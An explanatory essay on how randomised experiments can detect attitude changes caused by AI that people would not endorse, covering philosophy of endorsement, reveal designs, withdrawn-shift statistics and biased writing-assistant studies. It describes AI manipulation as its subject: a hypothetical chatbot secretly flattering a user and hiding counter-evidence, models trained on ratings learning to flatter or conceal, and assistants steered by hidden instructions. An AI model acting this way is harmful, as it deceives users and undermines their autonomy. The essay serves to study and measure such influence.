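# How experiments can detect attitude changes caused by AI that people would not endorse

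## What it means not to endorse a change in one's own attitude

Randomised experiments have shown that a conversation with an AI system can change what a person thinks about an issue, and so can a writing tool that suggests the next few words. These experiments leave open whether the person would stand by the new view after learning how it came about. Some people would, but others would want their old view back, which means they do not endorse the change. To detect such changes, an experiment has to measure more than their size, and designing one requires a clear idea of what endorsement is.

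Suppose Ruth and Karim each talk to an AI system about a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city centre. Both start at 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and both finish at 55. Ruth's system gave her traffic and air-quality figures from cities with such a charge, including one where it had achieved little, and she looked up two of the sources. Karim's system had instructions to win support for the charge. It agreed warmly with his complaints about traffic, left out every finding against the charge, and phrased its summaries so that the charge seemed to be his own idea, all without Karim noticing.

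The two changes are identical on the scale. But if somebody told them both the full story a week later, Ruth probably wouldn't mind, while Karim might be angry and go back to 40. He might also be angry but stay at 55, because he has since thought about it and would like fewer cars.

An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue, policy, person or thing, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale like this one. A value is a standard by which a person evaluates many things, such as fairness or personal liberty. It is more general than an attitude and usually more stable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If that is right, a fifteen-point change in Ruth's attitude to a congestion charge can have different causes. She may have learned new facts but still weigh clean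 air against convenience as before, in which case she can judge the change by her old values. Or she may now weigh the two differently, in which case the values she would use to judge the change have also changed.

There is some evidence that AI can reach that deeper layer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment with "strict change", "lenient change" and control groups. It found shifts in ratings of immorality that persisted for 14 days. The paper describes the effect as domain-specific, which puts it somewhere between an attitude and a value in the sense used here.

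A person endorses a change in their own attitude when they accept it knowing that it happened and how it came about. Karim at 55 supports the charge, but he has not yet endorsed the change in his attitude, because he does not know that the AI pushed him.

### How random assignment isolates an influence

To say that an AI system influenced someone, one has to say "relative to what?" In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare the person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe how Karim's preferences would have developed without the chatbot, because he used it.

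Random assignment replaces the missing Karim with a group. Chance decides which participants get the exposure, meaning the contact with the AI that the experiment is about, and which go into a control group that gets no persuasion or a harmless substitute, such as a chat about gardening. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, whether in their old opinions, in what they read that morning or in anything nobody thought to measure. With enough people, these differences mostly even out. Suppose both groups start at 40 on average, and the exposed group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The shift, the average difference in attitude that the exposure causes, is then 9 points, because 3 of the exposed group's 12 points would have come anyway. If people had chosen for themselves whether to talk to the AI, the 9 points might only mean that people who are warming to the charge like to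 talk about it. Random assignment yields only a group average, so it cannot show how many of Karim's own fifteen points the AI caused. But only an individual can endorse a change, and much of the difficulty in these experiments comes from connecting the group's average shift to individual endorsement.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both this and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main proposals and gives counterexamples to nearly all of them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, of which the target is unaware and could not easily become aware. This fits Karim's case but excludes a teenager nagging for a new phone,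 which people do call manipulative. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Leaving out the unfavourable findings would count as trickery, but nagging and peer pressure would not, so some writers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, but this leaves open which reasons matter, such as moral reasons or the target's own. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists.

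Experimenters do not need a settled definition of manipulation to study it. Anne Barnhill, as the entry also reports, advises identifying the particular feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. A researcher can look for flattery or one-sided evidence in a transcript, for example.

Even with a perfect definition of manipulation, we would not know whether a person endorses a change, because manipulation concerns the method and endorsement concerns what the person thinks of the result. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Tonya may well be grateful when she finds out. Conversely, someone persuaded by accurate figures to give up an old loyalty may wish the conversation had never taken place.

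### What philosophers have said about standing by one's own attitudes

The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 observation that people have desires about their own desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe his example of two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to be what moves him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to be moved by. Applied to attitudes, this idea gives the experimenter a second question to ask alongside the rating. Karim's rating is 55, and the experimenter can also ask whether he wants to be someone who holds that view. Many participants may be wantons about congestion charges, so the questionnaire should allow the answer "I have never thought about it."

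That second question needs careful wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean merely acknowledging it or approving of it. A participant who regrets a new opinion can still truthfully agree that it is now hers. A larger gap in Frankfurt's account is that it leaves out how a person came to have their wants. It tests only whether those wants fit together at a given time, so Karim would pass even if the AI had changed both his view and his wish about what view to have.

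John Christman built his account around that gap. His original version, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), depends on whether the person resisted the development of a desire while attending to it, or would have resisted had she attended to it. A later version tests the attitude itself. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a woman devoted to revolutionary activities who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her commitment on learning this, it was not autonomous. The test is how she now relates to the commitment given its origin, not what she thinks of the origin. A man may think that his parents were too strict and still accept the character they gave him. By the same reasoning, the Karim who is furious with the chatbot and stays at 55 has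 endorsed his change, and a questionnaire that covers only his feelings about the chatbot will misclassify him.

Failing Christman's test means feeling alienated from the attitude, which involves wanting to repudiate it and feeling constricted by it as if by an outside force. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that Christman wavers between alienation and deep alienation, and that if only the deep kind counts, almost every attitude passes. This problem is worse in an experiment on ordinary attitudes. Christman's 2009 formulation, which Quante quotes, concerns a person's "basic organizing values and commitments", and hardly anyone will feel deeply alienated from a fifteen-point shift in their attitude to a road toll. An experimenter who uses the test for such attitudes therefore has to loosen it, most naturally by letting people take back some of the change instead of all or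 none of it. Christman's hypothetical question about how a person would feel if she knew how her attitude came about needs no adjustment, because an experimenter can simply tell her.

The third account examines the process of change rather than the person's verdict on it. In a 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. Her examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it so dull that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something, and after weeks of attentive listening he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Loving jazz is unobjectionable in itself, so the difference must lie in how each of them came to love it. For Ammann, the difference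 is self-determination and whether the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process.

She adds a harder case, Finley, whose recommendation feed kept showing him jazz videos until he was obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley or asked him whether he wanted this. Karim's case is much closer to Finley's than to Elsa's. He could have closed the chat at any time, but he had no reason to because he could not see where it was heading. Ammann does not claim that self-determination settles cases like these. Her account is still useful to experimenters because they can check much of it against the design of the exposure, without asking anyone how they feel. She also argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A study that counted every attitude change as harm would therefore misclassify Ruth's.

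### When the changed person is the judge

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want, have a particular reason to worry about such changes, because they train systems on human preferences that the systems can change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may score better by soothing her health worries than by holding her to the diet. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual method of training chat models on human ratings has a similar flaw, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

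At the end of the story, Alice is satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but it would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction. Her approval proves very little if she is judging the change by the values it gave her, as she may be.

The same paper gives a numerical example. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates being influenced this way at −100, but once converted, he rates each further round at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so converting him counts as a benefit. Most readers will want the original Bob to decide, which would rule out the conversion. But if the story is changed so that the influence looks beneficial, the same rule locks him into a view he would have been glad to outgrow. Ruth's earlier self had not seen the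 figures from other cities, and it is hard to see why that self should have a veto. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each either encourages influence that people would not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable course.

Frankfurt's critics objected that if manipulation can taint a person's desires, it can also taint her reflective judgements about those desires, so checking each level against a higher one would never end. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in law. Asking whether a policy makes people better off by their own standards gives no single answer when the policy changes those standards, since they might be happy either way. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, discusses Bernard Williams's political principle that people's acceptance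 of a justification for coercive power should not come from that same power. A chatbot does not coerce anyone, but by similar reasoning, people's approval is poor evidence in an AI's favour if the AI itself produced that approval.

Experiments can still be useful despite this circularity. Christman requires that the reflection itself be free of distorting factors, and researchers can partly meet this condition, for instance by making sure that the explanation of what happened does not come from the system that did the persuading. The circularity is also a matter of degree. A short chat about a road toll leaves nearly all of Karim's values unchanged, so he can judge his new opinion by mostly the same values he held before. Months of daily conversation about how to live could change many of the values he would use to judge.

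### If every attitude has outside causes

A sceptic may reply that Karim's attitudes were never free of outside influence. His views on traffic came from his parents, his commute and the newspapers, and nobody asked him to endorse those influences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a strong case that such influence is normal. Institutions shape preferences on purpose, for example through public health campaigns against smoking, and no system that structures interaction is neutral.

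Every attitude has outside causes, so influence alone is no fault, but that does not make every influence acceptable. In the encyclopedia entry on manipulation, Jones is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. The analogy does not show which influences are like that shove, so a test is needed. The endorsement test is whether the person still holds the attitude once she knows about a particular cause, and an attitude can pass it despite having outside causes. Random assignment isolates the particular cause, because other influences, such as parents and newspapers, act on both groups alike.

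### Four standards

An experimenter can put the question of endorsement to a person at four different moments, and the answers may conflict.

The earliest time to ask people what kinds of influence they would accept is before the exposure. The AI has not yet influenced them, so their answers avoid the circularity. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% did not consent to such influence merely by not opposing it. Advance endorsement works better for methods than for conclusions. Ruth could have agreed beforehand to look at evidence, but not to hold a view before seeing the reasons for it.

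Endorsement after the reveal comes closest to Christman's test. In a reveal, researchers tell participants what the AI had been set up to do and in which direction it pushed, and then measure the attitude again. The part of the shift that disappears, the withdrawn shift, is only a first estimate of what people would take back, because some participants will give the answer they guess the researchers hope for.

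A participant who answers seconds after a surprise has not thought much, so a third standard is endorsement after reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for harmful influence in real conversations with AI, gives usable criteria for good reflection. It counts a change as genuine moral learning when the user has thought over the AI's perspective, integrated it, and feels that the new view represents her own values. Regret counts against the AI only if it concerns the values she adopted through the interaction, not if she is only sorry that an action turned out badly. But reflection can itself do damage. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever, the announcement shakes them both. An attitude that weakens under scrutiny may therefore have been sound,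 so a fair test would have the control group reflect in the same way.

The last standard is endorsement over time, which means that the person still stands by the change weeks or months later, in ordinary life, when the surprise has worn off. Researchers need to ask people about this directly, because they cannot infer endorsement from persistence alone. The shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days may have lasted because people had come to agree with them, or because nothing had prompted anyone to reconsider. A shift can also fade because people forget, rather than because they reject it.

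## Defining what the experiment should estimate

The AI's effect on Karim is the difference between the 55 he gave the congestion charge after using the chatbot and the rating he would have given that same evening without it. Nobody knows that second rating, so his change from 40 to 55 does not measure the effect. If he would have answered 43, the AI moved him by 12 points. If an hour in a traffic jam had already brought him to 50, the AI moved him by 5.

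Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Before-and-after comparisons do work in some cases, such as Holland's example of a light switch. We conclude that flicking the switch turned on the light because we assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and that its earlier darkness did not affect how the bulb responded. Neither assumption is safe for opinions, because they drift, and rating the charge once may make Karim think about it more. Ratings are also noisy. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* warns that single questions are often unreliable and that using them contributes to reports of corrections backfiring. Averaging several questions reduces the noise, but it doesn't supply the missing rating.

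Researchers can still estimate the average effect across a group, because the average of everyone's individual effects equals the average rating with the exposure minus the average rating without it. Those two averages can be estimated from different people if people are randomly assigned to the two conditions. Researchers cannot use the same method to estimate how widely the individual effects vary around their average.

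Very different individual changes can produce the same difference between groups. Suppose participants answer yes or no, and 40% of the control group and 55% of the exposed group support the charge. The AI may have won over 15% of people and left the rest as they were, but the figures would be the same if it had won over 55% and put off 40%. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, show that a larger sample does not remove this ambiguity. When support in both groups lies between 5% and 95%, no valid 95% prediction for a single participant can exclude the possibility that the AI won her over, that it put her off or that it made no difference. It is implausible that a chatbot would put off 40% of its audience, but that judgement relies on knowledge from outside the experiment.

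### Four groups

A study of endorsement therefore has to put its question in terms of group averages. Researchers can do this with two random assignments. One decides whether a participant gets the persuasive exposure or the control task. The other decides whether she gets the reveal before her final rating or learns the truth only afterwards, in the debriefing that research ethics requires. Crossing the two gives four groups, and m(exposure, reveal) stands for the average final attitude in each, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results might look like this:

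| | No reveal before the final rating | Reveal before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | m(0,0) = 50 | m(0,1) = 50 |
| Persuasive exposure | m(1,0) = 60 | m(1,1) = 56 |

The total shift, T, is the effect of the exposure when nobody has explained it:

T = m(1,0) − m(0,0) = 60 − 50 = 10

The surviving shift, S, is the same comparison among people who have had the reveal:

S = m(1,1) − m(0,1) = 56 − 50 = 6

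The withdrawn shift, W, is the rest:

W = T − S = 10 − 6 = 4

The withdrawn share is W/T, here 4/10 or 40%.

W also equals the drop that the reveal causes among exposed people (60 − 56 = 4) minus any drop it causes among unexposed people (50 − 50 = 0). The averages of 60 and 56 come from different groups, so the example doesn't show anyone changing her mind back. W compares people who know what the AI was doing with similar people who don't.

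The reveal has to come after the exposure, because people can only withdraw a change that has already happened. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some of them saw its actual instructions before the conversation, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure. The forewarned participants reported more arguing back, so the warning probably prevented part of the shift, and the difference can't be read as a withdrawn share of one half. The experiment also had no unexposed group, so 12.6 is a before-and-after rise and not the total shift T. The difference between the groups is still sound evidence about forewarning, because participants were randomly assigned to see the instructions.

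### What the control group hears in the reveal

Participants in the m(0,1) group have nothing to take back, because their chat was about gardening and contained no persuasion. Researchers can truthfully tell them this, and also that other people in the study talked to an AI system instructed to win support for the congestion charge. The m(0,1) group then rates the charge like everyone else.

Their ratings show the effect of the news by itself. Hearing that somebody has used an AI to campaign for the charge may make people suspicious of the charge, even if they never encountered the AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, and the researchers ask whether such reactions extend to the cause itself. Suppose they do, and m(0,1) is 47 instead of 50. Then S is 56 − 47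 = 9 and W is only 1. A researcher without this group would compare 56 with the original 50 and report that people had withdrawn four points, when three of those points were due to the news alone.

Research on misinformation has used the same design. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested whether a fact-check could lead people to believe a false claim they had never heard before. Their first experiment independently varied whether participants saw a set of obscure claims and whether they saw fact-checks of them, then tested participants a week later. The group that saw only the fact-checks made it possible to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the original claim. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, Ecker and colleagues found substantial evidence against fact-checks spreading belief in false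 claims.

Many studies leave this group out. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, measured vaccine hesitancy in three groups: people who read misinformation about COVID-19, people who read it and then received a standard debriefing, and a placebo group. Their data supply three of the four averages. Calculating W from them requires assuming that the debriefing would not have changed vaccine hesitancy among people who had read nothing false, which is plausible for a vague standard text but less so for a detailed one.

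Even the full design has a gap, because researchers cannot truthfully tell the control group that the AI was trying to influence them. The control group's reveal contains only the general facts about the study, so subtracting their reaction removes the effect of learning those facts but not the effect of learning that one was a target.

### When a withdrawn shift is evidence of non-endorsement

W is a difference between ratings. Treating it as evidence that people do not endorse their change requires assuming that, besides any effect it has on everyone, the reveal affects exposed people only by showing them how their attitude changed, so that they no longer accept some or all of the change. This assumption can fail in several ways.

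One is resentment at the deception. A participant who feels tricked may rate the charge lower to get back at the chatbot or the researchers, even though she would stand by her new view when calmer. Her anger should not count under Christman's test, but W includes its effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) interpret a drop of this kind after a reveal as reactance, a defensive response to feeling manipulated, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, anger barely differed between the groups and averaged below 2 on a seven-point scale. That is only mildly reassuring, because the participants who were shown the instructions saw them in advance, and someone who finds out afterwards has more reason to be angry.

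Resentment is hard to tell apart from justified distrust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)* found that disclosing an AI agent's manipulation reduced the change in people's beliefs and also lowered their trust in the agent, especially their belief that it was acting in good faith. If Karim gives less weight to the chatbot's traffic figures because he now knows that it left out the unfavourable ones, he is withdrawing part of his change for a good reason. If he rejects a figure that he would accept from the city's own report, he is not really judging the figure. Someone who merely takes back a change should return to about where she would have been. Ratings below that point, which make S negative and the share greater than 100%, suggest that something else is pushing them down. This can also be reasonable, though, if people infer that a cause that needs tricks must be weak.

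Demand effects, changes in answers that arise because participants guess what the researchers want, are a serious threat here. A participant who has just read in the reveal that the AI tried to push her ratings up can guess that the researchers expect them to come down. Neutral wording and anonymous answers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Some participants will instead stick to their rating to avoid looking gullible, which makes W too small. Clayton and colleagues faced a similar problem with an improved debriefing that made participants affirm that they had seen false information. It corrected their beliefs far better than the standard text, but the researchers leave open how sincere those answers were.

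Some participants don't believe the reveal. They know that the study deceived them once, and they may suspect a second deception. Others may accept that the AI had such instructions but be sure that it had no effect on them. Both groups leave their ratings unchanged, so W understates how much they would take back if they were convinced. Researchers can ask people whether they believed the explanation, but they cannot just drop those who did not. Sceptical people probably differ from trusting ones in other ways, and the group without a reveal contains unidentified sceptics, so dropping sceptics from only the group that got the reveal would undo the random assignment.

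A person can also believe the reveal and want to return to her old view, but be unable to. Ecker and colleagues describe how people often continue to rely on misinformation in their reasoning after a clear and credible correction. The surviving shift may therefore include changes that people would reject if they were aware of their influence, so a researcher should not label all of S as endorsed.

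### The two meanings of 40 percent

In the worked example, the exposed group averages 56 after the reveal. Suppose for simplicity that the AI had moved everyone from 50 to 60. Then 40% of participants may have returned to 50 while the rest stayed at 60, or every participant may have moved 40% of the way back, to 56. Both cases give an average of 56 and a withdrawn share of 40%.

These are very different findings. In one case, a large minority rejects the AI's influence on them and the majority has no complaint. In the other, everyone keeps most of the change, as people might after hearing that a useful source was somewhat biased. An average of 56 could also result from people moving in opposite directions. Half of the participants might fall by 12 points while the other half, annoyed at the suggestion that a machine could sway them, rise by 4.

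The limit on individual effects applies to the reveal as much as to the chat. *What's the Harm? (2022)* considers treatments that hurt some people and help others. Even experimental data cannot identify the fraction of people hurt, and an average effect of zero does not make a treatment harmless. Similarly, a W of zero does not mean that nobody wants their old view back. Researchers can set upper and lower bounds on such a fraction, and the paper tightens them using information from before the treatment, which here would include each participant's rating before the exposure.

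The distribution of the final ratings could also help distinguish full reversal by some participants from partial reversal by all, if everyone started at 50 and the AI moved everyone to 60. Full reversal by some would then leave two clusters, at 50 and 60, while partial reversal by all would leave one. Real participants start at different points on the scale and the AI moves them by different amounts, so the clusters blur together.

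A researcher might instead ask the same people for a rating just before and just after the reveal. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but over two minutes instead of two weeks. Holland's light switch is a better model for the shorter interval, because opinions about road tolls rarely drift that fast. The drawback is that people have just committed themselves to a number, which may make them reluctant to change it or very aware that they are supposed to.

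### Dividing by a small shift

The withdrawn share is unreliable when T is small, although it is easy to quote and seems to allow comparisons between studies with different scales. Suppose the average for the group behind m(1,0) comes out one point too high by chance. T and W both contain that average, so in the worked example they become 11 and 5, and the share rises from 40% to 45%. If the average is one point too low, they become 9 and 3, and the share falls to 33%. For a weaker exposure with the same true share, where T is 2 and W is 0.8, the same two errors give shares of 1.8/3, or 60%, and −0.2/1, or −20%. If the average is two points too low, T is zero and the share is undefined.

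Such uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, it would contain the true value 95% of the time. *Ratios (2007)* explains that Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate the interval for a fraction, gives an unbounded interval when the denominator is not clearly different from zero. The data then cannot confine the share to any finite range. A common shortcut, the delta method, always gives a finite interval, which can look more informative than it is. Simulations in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations (2019)* show that when the denominator is near zero, delta-method intervals can contain the true value less often than the stated rate, even in fairly large samples, and researchers cannot tell this from the output.

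W is uncertain even when T is not, because it combines the errors of four averages, and it needs a much larger sample for the same precision. In Clayton and colleagues' study, the misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points without a debriefing and by 8.4 points with one. The difference is 5.9 points, which would be a withdrawn share of 41%. But the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is 3.6 points. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13, so the debriefing may have removed none of the effect or almost all of it. The 8.4 points that remained are more certain, with a standard error of 2.9, and support the researchers' conclusion that some of the effect survived.

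It is safer to report T, S and W in scale points, each with its interval, and to give the share only when T is clearly different from zero. If T is only one point, a share of 80% amounts to 0.8 points, though the percentage sounds alarming.

### Learning from the people who were not swayed

Economists have a related problem when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) approaches it without a reveal, starting from the people who would make the same choice under either presentation, or frame.

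In the 2018 working paper of the same name, Goldin and Reck imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. If they have to opt out, 65% do. The 40% who opt in go against the default, so they presumably prefer to share their data. The 35% who opt out presumably prefer not to. Together, these groups make up the 75% of customers who choose the same way under either default, and 53% of them (40/75) prefer to share. The other 25% take whichever default they are given, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. The share of all customers who prefer to share must therefore be between 40% and 65%.

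This works even though each customer appears under only one default, but it requires four assumptions. First, people's true preferences must not depend on the frame. Second, assignment to the frames must be unrelated to how people would choose, which randomisation guarantees. Third, people who would choose the same way under both frames must be choosing what they want. Fourth, the frame must not push some people in the opposite direction from others. Without the fourth assumption, the range for all customers widens from 40–65% to 5–100%.

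The same method applies to the yes-or-no version of the congestion charge question, with the persuasive chat as the frame. Support was 40% in the control group and 55% in the exposed group. If the AI turned nobody against the charge, 85% of people would have given the same answer with or without the chat, and 40/85 of them, or 47%, support the charge. This is a reasonable estimate of opinion among people whom the AI did not sway. The method gives no estimate for the other 15%, whose endorsement is in question, unless we assume that they resemble the rest. Goldin and Reck's own data give a reason to doubt that assumption, because in records of a workplace pension plan, the employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol.

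The requirement that the frame be irrelevant to what people want is even harder to meet. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes which option she has reason to prefer. A conversation that supplies accurate traffic figures can also change which option people have reason to prefer. A default setting, or a writing tool that happens to suggest "agree" before "disagree", is much closer to a true frame.

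For people whom a frame does sway, Goldin and Reck suggest looking for something, such as time pressure, that changes how easily the frame sways them but not what they want. A reveal could serve this purpose if it only weakens the AI's influence. People's answers afterwards would then help indicate what they themselves think of the charge. But if the reveal also makes them dislike the charge because of who was promoting it, it has changed the preference it was supposed to uncover.

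## Exposing people to a biased writing assistant

Suppose Karim is writing a post about the congestion charge for a neighbourhood forum. He types "The charge would" and pauses, and his software suggests "make our streets quieter and safer" in grey. He can press a key to accept the words or keep typing. If the software is biased towards the charge, it will offer him many endings like this one and hardly any about people who have to drive to work. By the end of the post he may be keener on the charge than he would otherwise have been, even though he never talked to a chatbot and nobody argued with him.

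Researchers can turn this into an experiment quite easily because they control the software. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that such suggestions can shift opinions on a public issue. They recruited 1,506 American adults online and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, as a reply on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. They randomly assigned each participant to write alone, with an assistant that argued for social media, or with one that argued against it. The researchers picked this topic because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think it over. That makes a shift easier to find, but the result may not carry over to topics on which people have already made up their minds.

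### Biasing the suggestions

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Whenever participants paused, the editor sent their text to the model, and about 1.5 seconds later a suggested continuation began to appear letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or ignore it.

The software biased the model by placing a hidden instruction before each participant's text, asking it to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. In early trials this worked until someone argued firmly for the other side, and then the model continued that person's argument instead. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without it, the people who most disagreed with the assistant's assigned view would have been least exposed to that view, and the assistant would partly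 have become a tool that agreed with everyone.

Even so, the suggestions did not support the intended side consistently. Raters labelled a sample of them and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported that side, compared with only 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun. Participants therefore partly determined their own exposure by what they wrote and how often they paused. Random assignment makes it fair to compare people who had different assistants, but not to compare people who saw many suggestions with people who saw few.

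The analysis also has to keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of how much of the assistant's text they accepted. People accepted more when the assistant already agreed with them, so dropping those who accepted nothing, about one in four, would leave a group that leaned towards the assistant's side from the start. Overall, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

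### The text moved further than the opinions

An experiment of this kind can measure both expressed opinion, the view in the text, and held attitude, the writer's own view. Jakesch and colleagues measured both. To measure expressed opinion, they split the posts into 9,223 sentences and asked 500 independent judges whether each sentence argued that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. Where more than one judge labelled a sentence, the labels agreed 84% of the time. To measure held attitude, they surveyed the participants after the writing task. The central question was whether social media is good for society overall, and they did not put it directly after the task, so that fewer people would connect the two.

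| | Sentences arguing that social media is good | Survey answer "yes" | Survey answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in favour | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| No assistant | 28% | 35% | 33% |
| Assistant against | 18% | 26% | 41% |

Each assistant shifted the opinions expressed in the posts by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Survey answers shifted less, by 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A researcher who had collected only the posts would have greatly overestimated the change in people's attitudes.

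Convenience probably explains part of the effect on the text. Participants earned a flat $1.50, and accepting a suggestion is quicker than composing a sentence. Posts by participants who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose their own pace, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the groups, but it suggests that haste explains some but not all of the effect.

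Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' attitudes before the task, to avoid committing them to an answer. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand. That answer had also shifted, by 14% of its standard deviation. People's memory of their old opinion is therefore a poor substitute for an answer recorded before the exposure, especially in a study of endorsement, where participants have to judge how much their opinion has changed.

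### Choosing the comparison groups

The two assistants differed by 19 percentage points in the share of users who answered "yes". Comparing assistants that push in opposite directions keeps the editor, the interruptions and the grey text the same for both groups, so only the content of the suggestions can explain the gap. The gap alone does not show whether both assistants moved people or only one did. It also combines an upward shift and a downward shift, so using it as the total shift T would make a single assistant look about twice as influential as it was.

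Compared with people who wrote alone, the share answering "yes" was 10 points higher among those with the favourable assistant and 9 points lower among those with the critical one. The two assisted groups average 35.5% "yes" and 33% "no", almost exactly the figures for people without an assistant. If the favourable and critical pushes were equally strong, then merely having an assistant did not shift opinion either way.

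That check requires assistants biased in opposite directions. Suppose a study of the congestion charge has only a favourable assistant and a group that writes alone, and the assisted group ends up more supportive. The suggestions may have persuaded them, or the easier task may have put them in a better mood, which may make people more favourable to any proposal. A neutral assistant would rule out the second explanation, because its users would have the same convenience.

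Nobody knows how to build a writing assistant that has no bias. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an ordinary language model with no instruction to favour a side. Essays by people who used it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take no position. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more, so it may not have caused the whole difference. A second part of the study avoids this problem by having several models revise 86 finished student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. Even when instructed to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning. In one essay, a model changed the student's claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks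 into a claim that they did.

That evidence is about text, and a model that rewrites an essay does more than one that suggests the next few words. Still, it would be rash to assume that an unsteered assistant has no influence. A researcher could instead program the assistant to alternate between arguments for and against, but balanced arguments can themselves pull people towards the middle. Jakesch and colleagues' survey showed no sign of this pull, as between 30% and 33% of each group gave the neutral answer. However, one would not expect to find it there, because both assistants were strongly one-sided.

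The best comparison depends on what the researcher wants to know. To learn what happens when a company adds an assistant to its email program, researchers need a group that writes alone, since that is how people wrote before. To isolate the effect of the bias, comparing assistants with opposite biases gives a cleaner answer. This design also helps with the reveal, because researchers can truthfully tell both assisted groups that an AI system tried to influence them. Any general irritation at having been a target then affects both groups alike. Resentment against the side the assistant favored does not cancel out, because it moves the two groups' attitudes in opposite directions.

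### The same arguments as a list

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published a follow-up by largely the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). It reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

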